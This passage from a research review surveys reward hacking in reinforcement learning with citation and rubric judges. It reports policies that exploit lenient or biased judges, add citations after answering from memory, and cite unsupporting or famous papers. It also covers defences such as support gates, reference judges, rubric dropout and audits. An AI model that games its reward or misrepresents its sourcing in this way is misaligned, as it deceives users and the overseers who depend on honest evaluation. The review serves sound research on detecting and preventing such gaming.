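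Another method, FAITH, instead produced biographies that averaged three words, because the model was fine-tuned on short answers before reinforcement learning began. These biographies had the highest share of supported claims of any model, at 37.4%, but contained only 0.4 supported claims each. A support percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the number of supported claims.

One way to discourage filler is to decide in advance what a good answer should contain. DeepRubric does this with its criteria, and Zhang and colleagues with their list of necessary facts. A passage that supports an irrelevant statement doesn't add to their coverage score, and citing it can trigger the redundancy penalty.

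### Support from unreliable sources

A support reward doesn't measure a source's reliability, so a policy that chooses its own sources can score higher by searching for any page that agrees with what it is about to write.

The simplest safeguard is to limit where the policy can search. Chen and colleagues gave MedAgent-R1 access to clinical guidelines, official drug information, abstracts of published research and a database of medical facts. This excludes the worst sources, but an abstract can be out of date or describe a weak study. Their reward for good searches depends only on whether the results resemble the query.

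The choice of sources can greatly change the score. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for the models that wrote long answers. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Some of the rest were presumably true facts that Wikipedia left out, while others may have had support only from poor websites. A reward could give more credit for better sources, but someone would have to rate the sources, and none of the experiments in this section included such a reward.

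### Citations added after the answer

Chen and colleagues found signs of post-rationalization, or answering from memory and adding citations afterwards, when they trained MedAgent-R1 only to give correct answers. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims with no citation, or with one that didn't support the claim, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. They describe a hypothetical agent that correctly recommends a heart drug but says the trial it cites found a 38% reduction in events, when the trial found 14%.

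Their main remedy is a gate that gives a correct answer its reward of 1 only if every claim in the evidence summary has a support score above 0.7 from its own citations. If any claim fails, the support score for the whole summary becomes −0.5. With the gate and the other reward terms, the share of claims without proper support fell to 4.7%, and accuracy was 75.1%. Removing only the gate raised that share to 12.8%.

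An agent could pass the gate more easily by writing fewer claims or copying the evidence, but the summaries showed little sign of either. After reinforcement learning, they covered more of the evidence that doctors considered important and overlapped only slightly more with the sources.

The gate can catch a claim that the model wrote from memory only if the search results don't support it. To test whether the agent used its evidence, Chen and colleagues replaced the search results with results for unrelated questions. Accuracy fell by 16.6 percentage points for the agent trained with the gate and by 5.2 points for the one trained only on correct answers. The exact drops are doubtful because the test used 800 questions, but the accuracies with normal evidence match the averages for the full benchmarks. Still, the gap is large and suggests that the agent trained with the gate relied more on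 its search results.

An agent that fails when its evidence is irrelevant may only have learned not to contradict the text it is given. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can enforce support for a claim but can't ensure that the evidence influenced the decision.

### A small audit that found no gaming

A Stanford student project had no search results for the model to copy or misuse. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer medical questions and cite research papers from memory. A program looked up each reference in two databases of publications. The reward therefore measured whether a paper existed, not whether it supported the claim:

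reward = (real references − 2 × invented references) / all references − 0.1 × share of uncited sentences.

An answer with no references scored −1. On 40 test questions, with four answers to each, the share of invented references fell from 85.5% to 76.7%.

Goyal then looked for six signs of gaming the reward. The model did not reuse a few safe references for many questions, repeat references more often, leave citation marks without matching entries, or pack citations into a sentence. Answers with positive rewards had about as many references as the others, and most of the improvement came from fewer answers with only invented references.

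The result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the reward had an obvious loophole. The trained model averaged −1.31 and would have scored higher by citing nothing. Ignoring the small term for uncited sentences, an answer scores above −1 only if fewer than two thirds of its references are invented. The model rarely or never produced an answer without references during training, which is probably why it didn't learn to leave them out.

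The share of references that included a DOI, a permanent identifier that links to a paper, fell from 54% to 14%. Goyal sees this as the model learning not to invent identifiers. But a wrong DOI could also cause the program to reject a real paper, so some of the improvement may come from leaving out a detail that the program could check. Without a DOI, readers also lose the easiest way to find the paper.

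The trained model sometimes replaced relevant papers with famous ones. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the original model cited a study on that subject, while the trained model cited better-known work on anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. The audit did not count this as gaming because the papers were real, but a judge that checked whether they supported the claims would have rejected them.

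## When the reward rises and a second judge disagrees

A judge that checks support makes mistakes, and training reinforces the answers it overrates. An answer can get the highest score in its group because its sources support it or because the judge scored it too high, so overrated answers are more common among the top-scoring answers than in the whole sample. The judge's error rate on ordinary answers before training therefore understates its error rate on the answers that training reinforces.

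### A worked example

Suppose a policy answers hard questions with one cited claim each, and only 10% of its answers have support. The judge rejects 18% of supported answers and accepts 14% of unsupported ones, roughly the rates that Leung and colleagues found for GPT-5.4-mini. So it gets about 14% of all answers wrong.

The policy now writes eight answers to each question, and a program keeps one at random from those the judge accepts. Of every 1,000 answers, the judge accepts 82 supported and 126 unsupported answers, so 61% of the kept answers are unsupported.

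If fine-tuning makes the policy reproduce the mix of kept answers and the program then selects again, the result depends on whether the judge's errors are random. With random errors, the judge accepts 14% of unsupported answers in every round. If the errors are predictable, it always accepts one kind of unsupported answer, such as a claim that cites a page on the right topic, and always rejects the other kinds.

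| | Before selection | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors: answers with support | 10% | 39% | 79% |
| Random errors: unsupported answers the judge accepts | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Predictable errors: answers with support | 10% | 39% | 35% |
| Predictable errors: unsupported answers the judge accepts | 14% | 100% | 100% |

After one round of selection, the only unsupported answers left are the kind the judge predictably accepts. The judge then approves 93% of all answers, up from 21%, and further selection makes the answers worse.

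*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured such a rise on school mathematics problems. The judges saw each problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer. Before training, a three-billion-parameter judge accepted 27% of the wrong answers from a half-billion-parameter policy. In steps 101 to 150 of GRPO, it accepted 86%. A seven-billion-parameter judge went from 16% to 47% with the same policy.

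The larger judge accepted one solution in which the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Across 12 pairs of policy and judge, accuracy on new problems did not detectably improve. A reward for correct answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by about five percentage points, so that policy's lack of improvement was due to the judge rather than the training recipe. The smaller policy made no detectable gain with either reward.

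### Which errors a policy finds first

The other experiments that follow judge errors through training mostly use rubric rewards, so their results carry over to citation rewards only by analogy.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following tasks and health questions, using

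reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the planted feature, 0 if not).

The features were certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. In six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset, the policy learned to collect the bonus while the rubric score stalled or fell, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. On HealthBench, a set of health questions with criteria written by physicians, training raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bonus, but lowered it to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise.

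The policy began exploiting a bias sooner if the feature was already common in good answers. Wang and colleagues measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is above 1 when the feature is more common in successful answers than unsuccessful ones. For the health questions, the ratio was 1.02 for blessings, 0.91 for certain words and 0.57 for self-praise, and exploitation began at steps 68, 91 and 460 respectively. The three features exploited on the instruction-following tasks followed the same pattern. Six runs can't establish a general rule, but it is plausible that reinforcing good answers also reinforces the features that tend to accompany them, which gives the policy more chances to earn the bonus.

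If attribution judges behave similarly, a policy should quickly learn that a judge scores on-topic passages too generously, because nearly every good citation is also on topic. GPT-4o's partial labels in the TREC data suggest such a bias.

### How far the gains convince other judges

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied judges without planted biases. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same answers against the same criteria. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

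| Training judge | Agreement with panel before training (medical, science) | New credit rejected by the whole panel: medical | New credit rejected by the whole panel: science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83%, 76% | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92%, 92% | 15% to 21% | 19% to 28% |

With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. The medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, the training and panel scores rose together, and the HealthBench score stayed near its peak.

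The panel may also be wrong about some of the credit it rejected. On medical answers graded by experts, GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger training judge, scored 80.2 for agreement with the experts. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, so this judge was about as reliable as the panel. GPT-4o-mini scored only about four points lower, at 76.3, yet training against it went much worse. This is expected if selection magnifies a judge's weaknesses, but each setting had only one training run.

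Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types:

- *Partly met* (36%): the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some.
- *Implied* (35%): the judge inferred something that the answer never stated.
- *Imprecise* (29%): the answer was on the right topic or made a similar point, but not the one required.

GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many of these errors as GPT-4o-mini, with nearly the same split among the three types. All three types have likely counterparts in citation checking. A judge could score a partially supported sentence as fully supported, fill a gap in the source from its own knowledge, or accept a passage because it discusses the right subject.

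Even with the stronger judge, the trained model's answers were not better overall. The panel preferred them on 85.8% of questions when it used the medical criteria, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without those criteria. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and little penalised errors or padding. A second judge that applies the same criteria can't detect this problem. Similarly, a second attribution judge would give full marks to a copied or trivial sentence.

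### Credit for absent content

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, studied what they call vacuous credit, where a judge credits an answer for something it doesn't contain. In their example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. One criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

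Fan and Yoon tested how much such judges depend on the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever met the criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, they gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. The required content made a difference of only 11 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 25 for GPT-5.4-mini. These figures assume that GPT-5.5 deleted the content completely.

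One wrong award can make training reinforce an answer it should discourage. If four answers earn 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, GRPO gives the first an advantage of +1. If 0.2 of that answer's reward was for absent content, its reward should have been 0.4 and its advantage −1.41.

Fan and Yoon's remedy is to have the judge give three scores for each criterion:

credit = the lowest of (satisfaction, coverage, support).

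Coverage measures whether the required content is present, and support measures whether the available evidence backs it. With Qwen3-4B, the full method scored 13.0 on the accuracy part of HealthBench-Hard, a harder subset of HealthBench, while ordinary GRPO scored 10.6. Without the coverage and support checks, the method scored 11.8, so the checks seem to account for about half of the gain, but each result comes from one run.

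Lenient partial labels may work in much the same way. If a judge gives half credit to any passage that shares a subject with the claim, the policy can earn that credit without finding evidence, just as a medical model can earn credit for mentioning regions without asking where the patient lives. This is an inference, because Fan and Yoon did not test citations or partial labels. A developer could test it with little effort by deleting a claim's supporting sentence from the source and seeing whether the judge changes its label to no support.

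### Does the judge's ability matter more than the gap?

A policy might exploit a judge because the judge is inaccurate, or because the policy is too capable relative to the judge. Wang tried to distinguish these explanations by pairing two small policies with judges of different sizes and families. For each pair, Wang measured how well the judge separated right answers from wrong ones before training, and the gap between that ability and the policy's accuracy.

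Training fooled more skilled judges less badly (correlation −0.69). The correlation with the skill gap between judge and policy was weaker (−0.30) and not clearly different from zero. Speed also provided some evidence against the idea that a larger gap protects the judge. A judge about six times the size of its policy was fooled 3.5 times sooner than one about five times the size of its policy, even though the first pair had the larger gap in measured skill.

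However, Wang could not formally separate the two explanations with only 12 pairs. The gap is calculated from the judge's skill, so the two measures overlap. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a policy becomes more capable than its judge.

Results for rubric rewards point the same way. When Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to train policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of new credit that the panel rejected rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes.

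A judge's parameter count is a poor guide to how well it resists being fooled by a model trained against it. Among judges with seven or eight billion parameters, training led the Qwen judge to accept 37% of the wrong answers it had initially rejected, the Llama judge 67% and the OLMo judge 85%. A developer choosing an attribution judge would learn more from briefly training a model against each candidate than from comparing their sizes.

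### A second judge, and when to stop

The simplest defence is to score the policy regularly with a judge from another model family and never train on that score. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this every 20 steps while training Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the reference judge. On HealthBench-Hard, the reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%.

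A reference judge that is always too strict or too lenient by the same amount would not produce this divergence, so the divergence is more informative than the size of the gap. But if the reference judge's bias depends on writing style, its error could change as the policy's style changes. Yang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet only for periodic checks because it cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

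Stopping training when the reference score peaked would have avoided the later decline, but not the mistakes the model had already learned. In the medical run that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with GPT-4o-mini, the whole panel already rejected 39% of the new credit at the first checkpoint. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores also makes the chosen version look better than it is, so its final evaluation should use different questions.

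Mahmoud and colleagues also found a stopping signal that needs no second judge. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and calculated

average per token of [log *p*(answer, given the question) − log *p*(answer, given the question and the rubric)].

This signal approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same text without the rubric as it would with it. In every main run, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. A similar signal for citations might use a prompt that includes the definition of full support, but it would need to be tested separately.

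### Changing the criteria during training

Rubric Dropout leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't always raise the reward. The judge scores all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. The method needs no extra calls to the judge. The table gives average scores for the eight-billion-parameter model over steps 400 to 600. "Overcredited" is the share of criteria that the training judge credited and the reference judge rejected.

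| Share of criteria dropped | Medical score | Medical criteria overcredited | Science score | Science criteria overcredited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.4% | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 38.9% | 56.8 | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 37.2% | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Dropping about 60% of the medical criteria lowered the score to 27.7, perhaps because too few remained to describe a good answer. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, the reference score fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout and 21.5 without. The best medical scores during training were almost the same with and without dropout (31.5 and 31.2), so stopping training at the peak without dropout would have achieved nearly as much.

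The effect is also uncertain because most settings had only one run. Yang and colleagues ran 50% dropout twice for the four-billion-parameter medical model, and the runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1. The model without dropout averaged 23.2.

Dropout did not help with citations. At the end of training, the reference judge passed less than 1% of the citation criteria, with or without dropout. Dropout also may not suit a support reward, because a support reward applies the same test to every claim, while a rubric contains different criteria. If a policy has learned a kind of sentence that fools the judge, it will still be rewarded for that sentence whenever it is scored, even if random claims are left out. Switching between judges, or between differently worded prompts, would be closer to the original idea.

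### Errors that judges share

If three judges each accepted 14% of bad citations and made their errors independently, requiring all three to approve a citation would let through only 0.3% of bad citations. This rule would triple the number of judge calls. If each judge also rejected 18% of good citations, the rule would reject 45% of them.

Different judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a safety judge that estimates the probability that an answer is harmful. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers. Two other safety classifiers missed 15 and 16 of those 30, whereas independent errors would have given about three. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, a unanimous panel was no more accurate than its members, scoring 80.5 against the medical experts, within the range of the individual judges.

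A second judge may be least useful for catching errors that a good first judge misses. Wang showed a Llama judge wrong answers that Qwen judges had accepted. The Llama judge was hardly more likely than usual to accept those the weakest Qwen judge had accepted, but it was more likely to accept those the stronger Qwen judges had accepted.

Human audits can find errors that automatic judges miss. Lee and colleagues had two people label 200 answers from the last 50 steps of training. They found ten harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed, and no other language model tested caught more than one of the ten. The audit also showed that disagreement between judges can be misleading. When Jev had passed an answer but a reference judge had flagged it, people considered the answer harmful only 13.3% of the time.

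An audit of citations should include the highest-scoring answers, because selecting for high scores also favors answers whose scores are too high. The audit can still miss rare errors. If people check 200 randomly chosen high-scoring claims and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 1.5%. People also make mistakes, as the disputed TREC labels showed.

The form of the reward can make a judge's errors easier to exploit. When Lee and colleagues used Jev's probability as the reward, the amount of harm that passed Jev, according to their main reference judge, fell in all 11 runs. When they gave full reward to any answer with a harm probability below 50%, that amount rose in both runs. A cut-off gives the policy no reason to improve an answer that has just passed. The comparison of graded and yes-or-no credit by Pham and colleagues suggested a similar pattern.

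### Fabricated references in released models

Language models also invent papers and court cases when they cite from memory. One possible cause is training that rewarded answers for looking well sourced without checking the sources. For *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) ran a pre-registered test of this explanation, publishing the hypotheses and planned analyses before querying any model.

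Naboulsi compared 12 open-weight checkpoints from three model families. Each family had a base model and versions saved after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and at the end of training. The models answered 900 questions about law, science and medicine without a search tool. Some questions were about famous works, some were about obscure ones, and some had no correct citation.

Asking for citations raised the estimated share of answers containing a fabricated citation from 34% to 74% in the further-trained models, but lowered it from 9% to 1% in the base models. Asking only for a longer answer produced a rate of about 45%, so length explains only part of the rise. The 74% includes a correction for fabricated citations that the original check had accepted as real, and without that correction the figure is 57%. When Naboulsi added three more checkpoints, the rise in the further-trained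 models was almost unchanged, but one new base model also fabricated more when asked for citations.

The timing of the increase is evidence against blaming reinforcement learning. Compared with the base models, the odds of fabrication were about 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, and 17 times as high both after preference training and at the end. Most of the increase therefore came by the end of supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate examples and uses no reward, though preference training may have added to it.

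Contrary to another of Naboulsi's predictions, fabrication did not rise fastest for obscure works, where a real citation exists but the model is unlikely to remember it. A simple model trained to distinguish the answers by surface features of their citations ranked the final models' answers above the base models' 86% of the time, mainly because the final models gave more citations. An evaluator that counts references without checking them would therefore encourage fabrication, but the study doesn't show that any developer used one.

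Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven". The study never varied the reward, and models might fabricate references simply because they are told to provide some. It included no closed models, and it measured whether references existed rather than whether they supported the claims. It is therefore not evidence that support-based training causes deployed models to fabricate references. A reward that compares each claim with the text of its source should discourage fabrication, because an invented paper has no text to compare. Researchers could test the reward's effect directly by training copies of one fine-tuned model with rewards that differ only in whether a program checks the references.
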